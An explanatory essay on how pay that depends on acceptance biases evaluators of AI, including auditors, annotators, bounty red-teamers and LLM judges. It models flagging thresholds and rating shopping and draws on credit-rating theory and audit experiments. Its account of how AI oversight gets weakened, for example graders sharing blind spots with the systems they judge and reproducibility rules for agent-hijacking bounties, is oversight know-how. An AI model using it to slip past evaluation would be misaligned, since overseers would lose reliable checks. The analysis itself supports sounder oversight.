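# When AI evaluators and deployers are paid only if outputs are accepted

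## Who is paid for acceptance, and by whom

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) depend on evaluators to check it. Auditors inspect a system against a standard, contract workers grade its answers, outside testers try to make it misbehave, and increasingly a second AI model does the judging. Some of these evaluators receive acceptance pay, which is due only if a named party accepts the output, verdict or finding. Much ordinary trade works this way, but it becomes a problem when the evaluator's job is to find faults and the party who has to accept the result would prefer that there were none.

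Fairly Trained, a non-profit certifier, is a small example whose terms are fully public. It certifies generative AI companies that train only on data they own or have licensed, or on openly licensed and public-domain material. For its *Licensed Model Certification*, a company pays a submission fee with its written application, and then an annual fee only "if your submission is successful". The annual fee is therefore a contingent fee, meaning a professional fee that depends on the result of the work. A company with revenue above $10 million pays $500 to submit and $6,000 a year once certified, while one with revenue under $100,000 pays $150 and $500. Fairly Trained thus receives $500 if it refuses the larger company and $6,500 in the first year if it passes it, with possibly another $6,000 at each yearly re-evaluation. Depending on the applicant's size, between 77% and 92% of the first year's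 income from a successful applicant depends on the pass.

None of this shows that Fairly Trained certifies companies it should refuse. The sums are small, and its founder, Ed Newton-Rex, told VentureBeat that the fees cover costs and should not be prohibitive. Charging the full amount at submission would also deter applicants who were unsure of passing, and a certifier known for passing unqualified applicants would soon find that its certificates had lost their value. Still, the developer pays for a certificate meant for consumers who want to know which companies respect creators' consent. Those consumers rely on the certificate but are not party to the transaction.

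### What each role delivers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside inspection of the leading AI companies, defines a developer as a company that trains models from scratch or significantly extends what an existing model can do. A deployer uses an AI system to serve customers, whether or not it trained the model. Many companies are both. Developers earn money from the deployers and users who buy access to their models, and deployers earn money from their own customers. Developers and deployers pay for much of the work of checking AI.

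Annotators label, clean and correct the data that developers train on. They rarely work for the developer directly. Usually the developer pays an annotation vendor for the finished data, and the vendor pays the annotators. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, research for the Dutch organisation SOMO, Silva counted at least 30 companies supplying such work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some of them, such as Appen and TELUS Digital, employ or contract people to deliver a service. Others, such as Clickworker and Scale AI, run online platforms where independent contractors take on individual tasks. These contractors earn a fee for each task only if the client approves the result.

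Red-teamers attack a system as an adversary might and report the failures they find. Some earn a salary or a day rate from the developer, while others work for bounties. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty programme for safety problems in March, with rewards of up to $7,500 for serious and consistently reproducible issues, according to SecurityWeek.

An AI grader, also known as an LLM judge, is a language model that scores or gives verdicts on the outputs of AI systems in bulk. It earns nothing, but the developer or deployer that runs it pays for the computing, chooses the model, writes its instructions and can replace it, so a preference for lenient verdicts would have to enter by those routes. AI graders also have a weakness unrelated to incentives. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that an AI auditor running on the same model as the system it audits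 is likely to share its blind spots. If each misses a given fault 10% of the time, both miss it 1% of the time when their misses are independent and 5.5% of the time when the misses have a correlation of 0.5.

An auditor examines a system, or a whole company, against a standard and delivers a verdict that outsiders may rely on. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a US government report, recommends that AI auditors check, among other things, whether the system suits its purpose, performs as claimed and has data of adequate quality. The agency thought self-assessment was useful because a company has the best access to its own material. But it thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, because companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

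Auditors can be more or less independent of the company they audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses the conventional labels. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own products. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract does the checking, as when a public agency tests software it is buying. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body does it. But the audited company pays for most third-party audits of algorithms, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* notes. Raji and colleagues add that if the company also selects the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and has little to do afterwards, the audit may be no different in practice from a self-audit.

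### Flags, false passes and false alarms

Suppose an evaluator checks ten answers from a customer-service chatbot, and three are faulty because they promise refunds that the shop does not give. The evaluator flags three answers as failing the standard. Two of them are faulty, but the third is sound, so flagging it is a false alarm. The evaluator approves the remaining faulty answer, which is a false pass. Eight of the ten verdicts are right.

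Three of the ten answers were faulty, so someone who approved them all without reading them would still get seven right, with three false passes and no false alarms. With only one faulty answer in the batch, they would get nine right. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't show how the errors divide between false passes and false alarms, which matters partly because the two affect different people. A false alarm takes up the developer's time and perhaps delays a launch, while a false pass mostly harms customers, who may not learn for months that anything was wrong.

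Evaluators are seldom certain. This one might put the chance of a fault at 90%, 70% and 40% for the three faulty answers, at 50% for one of the sound answers, and at 20% or less for the other six. If it flags everything above 45%, it gets the result described: two faults caught, one missed and one false alarm. The 45% cut-off is its flagging threshold, the probability of a fault above which it flags an answer. With a threshold of 30%, it catches all three faults and still raises only one false alarm. With a threshold of 80%, it raises no false alarms but misses two faults. The evaluator's skill is the same in every case. Pay can shift the threshold by making one kind of error cost the evaluator more than the other, and a short formula gives the size of the shift.

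### Whose acceptance counts

An auditor delivers its verdict to the company it audits, which decides whether to accept the certificate, publicise the report and hire the same auditor again. The company will normally prefer a pass. Credit rating agencies, whose fees come from the borrowers they rate, are in much the same position. A company can also get the result it wants by choosing what the audit covers. HireVue, which sells AI assessments of job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. Raji and colleagues recount that HireVue controlled the scope, the audit covered the documentation of only one assessment, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

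Annotators work for a buyer who accepts or rejects the work itself. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for small online tasks that ran from 2005 until September 2026, the *Participation Agreement* let buyers reject a task "for good cause" and owe the worker nothing. Buyers had 30 days to decide. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), the platform then automatically approved any work they had not accepted or rejected.

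Red-teamers on a bounty also need a buyer's acceptance, but their buyer is the company whose product has failed. At OpenAI, for example, the company's bounty teams sort the submissions under rules the company wrote. If an attack uses hidden text to hijack a user's AI agent, the failure must recur at least half the time. An attack that works on one attempt in five does not qualify, however much damage it might do.

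A business can pay a deployer based on whether the business's own customers accept the output. Intercom, a customer-service software company, charges businesses $0.99 each time its AI agent, Fin, resolves a conversation. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a conversation counts as resolved if, after Fin's last answer, the customer either confirms that it helped or leaves without asking for more help. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, the charge is cancelled. A conversation also counts as resolved when the customer gives up in frustration and leaves, unless Fin has detected the frustration and passed the conversation to a person.

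| Role | Who pays | Who must accept | Likely direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Usually the audited company | The audited company | Towards a pass, so more false passes |
| Annotation vendor | The developer | The developer | Towards volume, and silence about flaws in the client's instructions |
| Annotator | The vendor, or the client through a platform | The client, sometimes through the vendor | Towards the answer the client seems to expect |
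| Red-teamer on a bounty | The developer | The developer's bounty team | Towards many reports of the rewarded kinds; false alarms, and neglect of other failures |
| AI grader | Nobody; its operator bears the running cost | Whoever selects and tunes it | Towards the verdicts its operator favours |
| Deployer paid per output | The business client | The end customer | Towards answers that end the conversation |

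These directions are predictions from the incentives alone, and they differ by role. An auditor who needs the client's approval has reason to flag too little, while a bounty hunter has reason to submit doubtful findings, at least where someone whose report is rejected loses only the time spent writing it. For annotators, the direction depends on what the client checks. If the client compares labels with a list of known answers, annotators have reason to match that list, including its errors.

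### What an unwelcome verdict can cost

Explicit acceptance pay is the easiest pressure to spot because it is written into the contract. Brundage and colleagues hold that payment for an audit should never depend on its results, but add that this rule alone is not enough. An auditor who has already received a fixed fee can flag a developer's new model without losing that fee, but may still fear losing next year's contract, which is repeat-business pressure.

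The developer can also refuse to let the auditor test its next model. This gives it leverage even over evaluators funded by philanthropy, one of the main sources of money for outside assessors of AI, because they can evaluate little without access and a grant cannot buy it. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers take part in these assessments voluntarily and have considerable say over the terms, so assessors may feel an unspoken pressure to soften their findings.

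Annotation vendors can depend on a single client for much of their revenue. Silva found single clients accounting for between 14% and 48% of a vendor's revenue. By comparison, rules on auditor independence commonly treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Google supplied about 30% of Appen's revenue when it announced in 2024 that it was ending their contract, and Appen then had to cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 direct employees. Google gave efficiency as its reason, and nothing suggests that it was punishing Appen for reporting faults. Even without such a precedent, though, a vendor can see that annoying its largest client might cost it much of its revenue.

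A single decision can apply more than one of these pressures. When a buyer on Mechanical Turk rejected a task, the worker lost the payment and their approval rating fell. CloudResearch, which helps researchers run online studies, reminded buyers that a lower rating could shut a worker out of future studies. For a task worth a few cents, the lower rating may well have been the larger loss.

### Why buyers pay only for accepted work

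A buyer of labels cannot watch thousands of strangers work. If every submission earned the fee, workers who clicked quickly at random would earn more per hour than careful ones. The right to reject work is a crude but inexpensive remedy. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Approving and rejecting work* recommended using it only against workers who were plainly making no effort, and called it inappropriate to penalise people for honest misreadings or for the buyer's own unclear instructions.

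Bounties rest on similar reasoning. A developer can't realistically pay every volunteer for every hour spent testing a chatbot, but it can promise money for any failure its staff can reproduce, which opens the work to people it would never have thought to hire. Similarly, when a vendor charges per resolved conversation, the client doesn't pay for a product that doesn't work, and the vendor, which is best placed to improve the product, bears the risk.

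Buyers can abuse the power to reject work. Mechanical Turk's terms gave the buyer ownership of the work as soon as the worker performed it, so a buyer who rejected a label and refused to pay for it still owned it. Amazon disclaimed any duty to settle disputes. The main restraint on buyers was reputation, since workers shared their experiences on other websites and avoided buyers who rejected work unfairly.

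Acceptance pay seems to work best when the accepting party can tell good work from bad and is better off knowing the truth. A householder who pays the plumber once the tap stops dripping meets both conditions. A house seller who pays a surveyor only for reports that do not put off the buyer may recognise a good survey and still prefer a bad one. A developer buying labels to train a model is mostly in the householder's position, because wrong labels make the model worse. But annotators now also test finished chatbots, as Silva notes, and the client for that work may have a launch date to meet. If annotators are still paid only for accepted work when they move from labelling photographs to judging the client's own product, a rule that once discouraged carelessness can start to discourage them from flagging problems.

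## How pay for acceptance changes the decision to flag a failure

How strongly acceptance pay discourages flagging depends on what else the evaluator stands to gain or lose. In a simple model of this trade-off, an evaluator has examined an item, such as a chatbot's answer or a whole system, and thinks it is faulty with probability p. The evaluator must either pass the item and earn w, or flag it and earn f. If it passes a faulty item, the error comes to light with probability d, and the evaluator then suffers a loss L in clients, lawsuits or reputation. If it flags a sound item, the error comes to light with probability e, and the evaluator then loses C.

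### The threshold

A pass is worth w − p·dL on average, because the evaluator collects w for certain and risks the expected loss dL only if the item is faulty. A flag is worth f − (1 − p)·eC, because a false alarm is possible only if the item is sound. An evaluator that cares only about its average earnings will flag when

f − (1 − p)·eC > w − p·dL

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > (w − f + eC) / (dL + eC).

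The right-hand side is the flagging threshold.

Suppose dL is 250 and eC is 50, on a scale where the usual fee is 100. These numbers are illustrative. If the evaluator earns 100 whatever its verdict, its threshold is 50/300, or about 17%. If it earns 100 for a pass and nothing for a flag, the threshold rises to 150/300, or 50%. In the earlier batch of ten chatbot answers, an evaluator paid only for passes would let through the faulty answer it had given a 40% chance of being faulty. If it were paid the same either way, it would catch all three faulty answers, but it would also flag the sound answer it had put at 50%, and perhaps one or two other sound answers near 20%.

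Suppose that false passes are rarely discovered. If L is 1,000, a dL of 250 means that one false pass in four is discovered. If only one in twenty is, dL falls to 50 and the threshold under acceptance pay becomes 150/100, or 150%. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the evaluator never flags anything, even an item it knows to be faulty. This happens whenever the gap in pay, w − f, is at least as large as dL. The cost of false alarms does not affect this condition, because an evaluator that is certain of a fault runs no risk of raising a false alarm.

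The condition gives a rough idea of how large a loss would deter a certifier like Fairly Trained from passing an applicant it knew to be unqualified. Fairly Trained earns $6,000 more in the first year if it passes one of its larger applicants, so the expected loss would have to exceed $6,000. If the chance of exposure were one in ten, exposure would have to cost it more than $60,000. A loss that large seems plausible for an organisation with nothing to sell except its reputation.

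For AI systems, d is probably low and e high. A developer's engineers can contest a flag within days, but customers who notice a wrong answer may be unable to trace it to whoever approved the chatbot. This pushes evaluators towards passing even when their pay is neutral. With dL at 50, the threshold under equal pay is already 50%. A low d also makes evaluators more sensitive to pay, because each unit of difference between w and f raises the threshold by a full percentage point when dL + eC is 100, compared with a third of a point when it is 300.

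Equal pay doesn't guarantee the right threshold either. If customers lose twenty times as much from a false pass as the developer loses from a false alarm, the evaluator should flag anything with more than about a 5% chance of a fault. It will do so only if its own expected losses from the two errors have the same ratio. Paying more for flags than for passes can lower the threshold too far. With the original losses, an evaluator that earned 100 for every flag and nothing for a pass would have a threshold below zero and flag everything.

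The model leaves out conscience. Most people dislike putting their name to something they believe is false, and this dislike has the same effect as increasing dL. Experiments are needed to measure the size of that effect.

### Why look for faults at all?

So far we have assumed that the evaluator has already formed its opinion. Usually it must also decide how hard to look for failures, and pay for acceptance affects that decision too.

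Suppose one item in ten is faulty and a thorough search will find any fault. Since 10% is below both the 17% and the 50% threshold, an evaluator that does not search will pass everything. Searching changes the outcome only for the faulty tenth, where the evaluator collects f for a flag and avoids the expected loss dL, but gives up w. The search is therefore worth 0.1 × (dL − (w − f)). If dL is 250, this is 25 under equal pay and 15 under acceptance pay, so a search costing 20 is worthwhile only under equal pay. If dL is 50, an evaluator on acceptance pay gains nothing from searching, because it would pass the item even if it found a fault.

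Avoiding tests may be a more serious problem in practice than suppressing findings, because it is harder to prove. An evaluator who suppresses a finding may leave notes and emails behind, while one who never ran the test has no finding to hide. Penalties aimed only at dishonesty make this problem worse, because evaluators can escape them by not looking for faults.

A fixed fee can weaken the incentive to work carefully. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models agencies that rate investments for issuers, the borrowers who want to sell them. In one version, the agency collects its fee before starting work and then chooses how accurate its analysis will be, and the issuer can't hold it to a standard. The agency chooses the cheapest analysis, which is no better than a coin toss. Issuers foresee this and stop hiring it. A monopoly agency that earns its fee only when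 the issuer buys the rating will invest in accuracy, provided that others can observe the investment. The result for fixed fees depends heavily on the assumption that investors punish agencies for lying but forgive honest mistakes. If mistakes also lost the agency business, it would have some reason to work even after being paid. Even so, replacing acceptance pay with a fixed fee only removes a reason to avoid finding faults, and doesn't supply a reason to find them.

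### Repeat business

A fixed fee also leaves the next contract at stake. Let V be the value of the client's future business and r the extra chance of losing it after a flag. A flag is then worth rV less than before, and the threshold becomes

(w − f + rV + eC) / (dL + eC).

If a flag adds a probability r of losing a contract worth V, the evaluator responds exactly as it would to an extra payment of rV for passing. With a one-in-five chance of losing a contract worth 500, rV is 100, and an evaluator on a fixed fee has the same 50% threshold for flagging as one that is paid only for a pass. An evaluator that is paid only for a pass and also risks losing the contract has a threshold of 83%.

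| Terms (eC = 50 throughout) | w | f | dL | rV | Flagging threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fee for either verdict | 100 | 100 | 250 | 0 | 17% |
| Fee only for a pass | 100 | 0 | 250 | 0 | 50% |
| Same fee, but a flag endangers the next contract | 100 | 100 | 250 | 100 | 50% |
| Fee only for a pass, and a flag endangers the next contract | 100 | 0 | 250 | 100 | 83% |
| Same fee, false passes seldom exposed | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
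| Fee only for a pass, false passes seldom exposed | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 150%: never flags |

Because V is usually several times the current fee, even a small r can matter. An evaluator with one dominant client, as some annotation vendors have, faces a much larger V with that client than with others, so under the model it should be most lenient with that client. In Bolton and colleagues' model, rating agencies are likewise more prone to inflate ratings for issuers that come back often or bring large issues.

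However, the sign of r depends on the client. A developer that will bear the losses from a faulty product may drop an evaluator for missing faults. In that case r is negative, so the hope of repeat business lowers the threshold for flagging a failure. The problem arises with clients who want the certificate more than they want information about faults, because r is then positive and the threshold rises.

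### Shopping among honest evaluators

Clients can also get false passes from honest evaluators by asking several and using the most favourable verdict, a practice called rating shopping.

Suppose that each evaluator's score equals a system's true quality plus an error, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the distance between them. Their average is unbiased, but half the distance has an expected value of 1/√π, or about 0.56, standard deviations of the error. A client who commissions two evaluations and publishes the better one therefore overstates the system's quality by that amount on average. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the general integral, which comes to 0.85 for the best of three. A University of Washington table puts the best of four at 1.03 and the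 best of ten at 1.54, so most of the benefit to the client comes from the first few extra evaluations.

If a system's true quality lies one standard deviation below the pass mark, a single honest evaluator will pass it 16% of the time. The chance that at least one evaluator passes it rises to 29% with two honest evaluators and 40% with three.

Shopping works less well when the evaluators make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bias from taking the better of two scores falls from 0.56 to 0.40 standard deviations. AI graders built on the same model should therefore give a developer less room to shop, but only because they share blind spots, so this is not a reason to prefer them.

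In a theory by Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), the bias in published ratings grows as evaluators disagree more. Jeon and Lovo (2013) set out the theory's assumptions in *Credit Rating Industry*, a survey of the research. Rating agencies report their findings truthfully, but the issuer sees each rating privately and decides which to publish. Some investors are naive and will pay a premium for a high rating whether or not it is accurate. Published ratings are then too high even though no agency has inflated its ratings, and the problem is worst for complex products, about which honest agencies disagree most. Evaluators of AI have no settled way to measure many of the properties they report on, so their honest opinions of the same system could easily differ widely.

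Readers who know that a client asked two evaluators and published the better rating can correct for the bias by subtracting 0.56 standard deviations, but they usually don't know how many evaluators the client asked. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, model the case where every investor is rational. If the market knows that a rating exists, the issuer has to disclose it. If investors are unsure whether there are hidden ratings, they allow for the bias on average and do not systematically overpay, but the published rating is a noisier guide to quality and some money goes to the wrong projects. Shopping for ratings therefore does harm even when all investors are rational, and naive readers make that harm worse.

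### When reputation restores honesty

The threshold formula takes L as given. Rating agencies have long argued that their L is very large because their whole business depends on investors' trust. Economists have tested this argument by modelling what determines L.

Bolton and colleagues' basic model has one rating agency and an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. The agency receives a private signal about the investment that is informative but sometimes wrong. The issuer sees the proposed rating before deciding whether to pay to have it published, and it never pays for a bad rating. Some investors are sophisticated and understand the agency's incentives, while others are trusting and take ratings at face value. If the investment defaults, investors can tell whether the agency contradicted its own signal, and an agency that did so loses its future profits. The agency inflates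 its ratings whenever the fee exceeds the expected loss of reputation, which is the threshold model's never-flag condition with f set to zero.

That expected loss can be much smaller than the value of the reputation. If the signal is right 80% of the time and bad investments default half the time, an agency that rates a bad signal as good has only a 40% chance of being exposed. Bolton and colleagues extend the model to two periods, so that the agency's reputation is worth whatever it can earn in the second. With these figures, the agency will be honest in the first period only if the second is worth at least two and a half times as much, which an agency near the end of a boom is unlikely to expect. Trusting investors add to the temptation to inflate ratings. Sophisticated investors learn nothing from an agency that always gives good ratings, so an inflated rating sways only the trusting ones,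 and the more of them there are, the higher the fee the agency can charge.

In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) model a rating agency whose reputation builds up over time. The agency may be honest by nature or opportunistic, and its reputation is the probability that investors assign to its being honest. It sees the quality of each project. A project with a bad rating gets no finance, so the agency earns no fee from it and investors never learn whether the rating was right. Mathis and colleagues find that concern for reputation keeps an opportunistic agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. If complex products are a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency will be lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate ratings. The fee for a good rating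 rises with the agency's reputation, so a trusted agency has more to gain from inflating one.

If this carries over to AI, a large accounting firm with a small AI audit practice has more reason to flag a failure than a firm that only audits AI, because a scandal could drive away the large firm's other clients. Those clients might not care, though, if they see AI audits as a separate business.

Competition between agencies may not help. Lo (2012), in *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries*, adds a second agency to the model of Mathis and colleagues and finds that agencies lie more often. Competition reduces the fees they earn from good projects, and so the value of a good reputation, but does not reduce the short-term gain from lying. In Bolton and colleagues' model, two truthful agencies do less good than one because the issuer can hide the worse rating, though they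 are still better than a single agency that inflates its ratings. Lo notes that the same conflict affects intermediaries who earn commission. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, find it in online platforms that publish sellers' reputations and take a share of each sale. These platforms have an incentive to inflate reputations because more trust leads to more sales.

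Concern for reputation can also distort an evaluator's ratings. Mariano (2008) considers agencies that have no conflict of interest and care only about the damage a mistaken rating would do to their reputation. Such an agency may ignore its private evidence and even contradict public information. A monopolist can be too cautious and give bad ratings to projects that the evidence favours, whereas competing agencies can become too bold and give good ratings to projects that are probably bad. Jeon and Lovo report that a patient, established agency can be truthful and let its record accumulate, but an entrant that must reach a certain standing within a fixed time to survive cannot credibly promise truthful ratings. Many firms that audit AI are young, and those that depend on investors' money may be in a similar position.

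Cole and Cooley, in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, are more optimistic. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound whether issuers or investors pay, and payment by issuers is efficient as long as issuers must disclose the ratings they obtain. They put more of the blame for distorted ratings on regulators who wrote ratings into their rules. A bank that must hold highly rated bonds needs the rating even if it doesn't believe it, so an agency can keep selling such ratings after investors stop trusting it. The rule reduces L in the threshold formula. A law requiring AI developers to obtain an audit certificate could have the same effect if it accepted one from any licensed auditor.

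## Experiments with human inspectors and advisers

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own state-certified auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change those terms for about half of a group of plants, and they report the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

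The old system was strict on paper. An audit team visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to both the plant and the regulator. Team members needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not keep a client for more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and a plant that filed no audit risked closure.

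The prices of the audit reports suggest that auditors skipped much of the measuring. Auditors and plants told the researchers that plants could buy a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), and the plants that disclosed a payment had paid 24,000 rupees on average. Doing the work properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

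### New terms for the auditors

The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it. A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees whatever it reported. Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits then independently rechecked a sample of the auditor's readings. For these back-checks, they arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20% chance of being back-checked, but the scheme set no penalty for inaccuracy in the first year. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the readings matched the back-checks.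 The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants that were still under the old rules, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

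The legal limit for suspended particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, but the true readings did not. This rules out two other explanations for the cluster, that plants cleaned up exactly as much as the law demanded or that a friendly regulator set the limit where most plants already were, because either would have made the true readings cluster there too. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Even for a clean plant, an auditor had a reason to write down a figure just inside the limit, because it cost less than taking a proper measurement.

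| Share of readings | Auditors, old rules | Back-checks, old rules | Auditors, new rules | Back-checks, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles: 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| All eight pollutants: 75–100% of the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| All eight pollutants: at or below the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

Across all eight pollutants combined, auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points under the old rules and by about 5 points under the new ones, a fall of roughly 80%. Some false reporting continued, as the figures for particles show, but auditors now reported many readings above the limit that they would previously have hidden.

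The change in reported compliance came from the terms of the work, not from better auditors joining the new scheme. In the second year, 15 of the 34 active audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. When the comparison was not limited to the same firm, the difference was 15 points.

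A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that pollutant concentrations were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the comparison group. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

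The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made almost all of the reductions. This fits how the regulator enforced the limit. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off a plant's power. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, the figure was under 10%. A plant slightly over the limit was unlikely to face severe action even if its auditor reported honestly, so accurate reports reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

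### Why the new terms worked

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together and had too few plants to test each one alone, so the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. All three should lower the flagging threshold. The fixed, centrally paid fee removed the extra pay for a pass, random assignment removed the client's power to drop an awkward auditor, and back-checks made a false pass more likely to be discovered.

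There is some evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new scheme. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but every auditor in the new scheme became eligible at the same time, so another change at the turn of the year could have contributed. Back-checks also seem to have helped. When the colleges began visiting plants under the old rules, auditors who had recently had a back-check reported more accurately at those plants, presumably because they realised they could be checked again.

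Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per audit than under the old rules, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that travelling to the plant and taking real samples added about 26,000 rupees in costs. An auditor who took the higher fee and kept inventing readings would have earned more than one who took real samples, at least until a back-check exposed the fraud. With random assignment but no back-checks, a plant could still have bribed whichever auditor it was assigned.

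The researchers put the cost of the reform at around $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, though they describe both figures as tentative. According to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the study, the regulator adopted random assignment and a second check of auditors' work in January 2015. Two years of data cannot show whether auditors would stay honest under such a system in the long run. They might eventually collude with the back-checkers, for example.

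### Garages that compete for drivers

Vehicle testing in New York State isolates the pressure to keep repeat business, because the state fixes the price of a test, which was then about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests from 11,423 licensed stations between 2007 and 2010. Most stations also repaired cars, and a driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to come back the following year. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year, about half of it gross profit. A garage that did all of that work could therefore lose about $1,100 a year by annoying the owner, many times the price of the test.

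If drivers can punish strict stations by going elsewhere, stations with more rivals nearby should be more lenient. Bennett and colleagues found that each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Since only 7% of cars failed, each extra competitor turned roughly one failure in a hundred into a pass.

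Stations in busy areas might differ in other ways, so the researchers looked for signs that leniency was the cause. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's or a utility's, had no customers to lose, and they did not pass more cars when there were more stations nearby.

More evidence comes from the computerised test, which reads a car's own record of faults. A mechanic can erase this record beforehand, but doing so also resets several indicators that become ready again only after some driving. Cars from 2000 or earlier could take the test with two indicators not ready, while newer cars could have only one, which made cheating on them harder. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by 0.25 percentage points for the older cars but made almost no difference for the newer ones.

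New stations reacted to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. They could not attract drivers with a lower price, and most stations that closed during the period had been testing for less than two years. A new AI auditing firm could be in a similar position if it has few clients and must quickly win more, although it can compete on price.

Nobody retested the cars, so these false passes are inferred from patterns in the pass rates, whereas in Gujarat a second measurement exposed them. Competitors also weren't assigned to stations at random. Competition explains only part of the leniency. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, cited by Bennett and colleagues, estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. Still, the results agree with Lo's theoretical finding that a second rating agency leads to more lying. The effect might be weaker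 where evaluators set their own fees, because New York fixed the price of the test and stations competed instead on service and, above all, on the test result.

### Experts who meant to be impartial

An auditor who writes down a reading without taking a sample knows that the reading is invented. The threshold model assumed that evaluators have similar self-knowledge, since they estimate the probability of a fault honestly before considering the pay. Conscience may stop such an evaluator from passing a known fault, but it doesn't help if the payment has already changed what the evaluator believes.

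In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues had advisers recommend one of two investments to a client, with a commission for recommending a particular one. Some advisers learned of the commission before they assessed the investments, and others only afterwards. Those who knew beforehand gave biased advice more often, although the commission was the same for both groups. This is probably because people who know which answer pays can weigh the evidence until that answer seems right, while those who have already formed an opinion would have to knowingly contradict it.

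Courts provide a harder test, because their expert witnesses are experienced professionals with a duty to be impartial. Records of real trials cannot settle whether payment biases them. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains, lawyers look for experts who are likely to support their side, so experts could favor the side that hired them even if payment had not changed their opinions.

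In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by deceiving the experts. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same sex offenders from the same files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the method. The experts received free training in two standard risk tests, and in return agreed to score files for an out-of-state agency at $100 each. When they came back three weeks later, a retired lawyer posing as counsel for one side or the other spent 15 minutes telling them about the case. The fee did not depend on the scores.

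One of the tests, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, requires the expert to judge traits such as glibness and superficial charm. On the three main files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence, on a scale where 30 is the usual threshold for considering someone dangerous. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Measurement error alone should produce a gap that large, in that direction, in fewer than 3% of pairs.

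The largest effect in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly picked prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly picked defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% without bias. The other test, the Static-99R, requires less judgement and showed a weaker effect. According to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), a blog post about the study, the difference on this test was statistically significant for only one of the four files.

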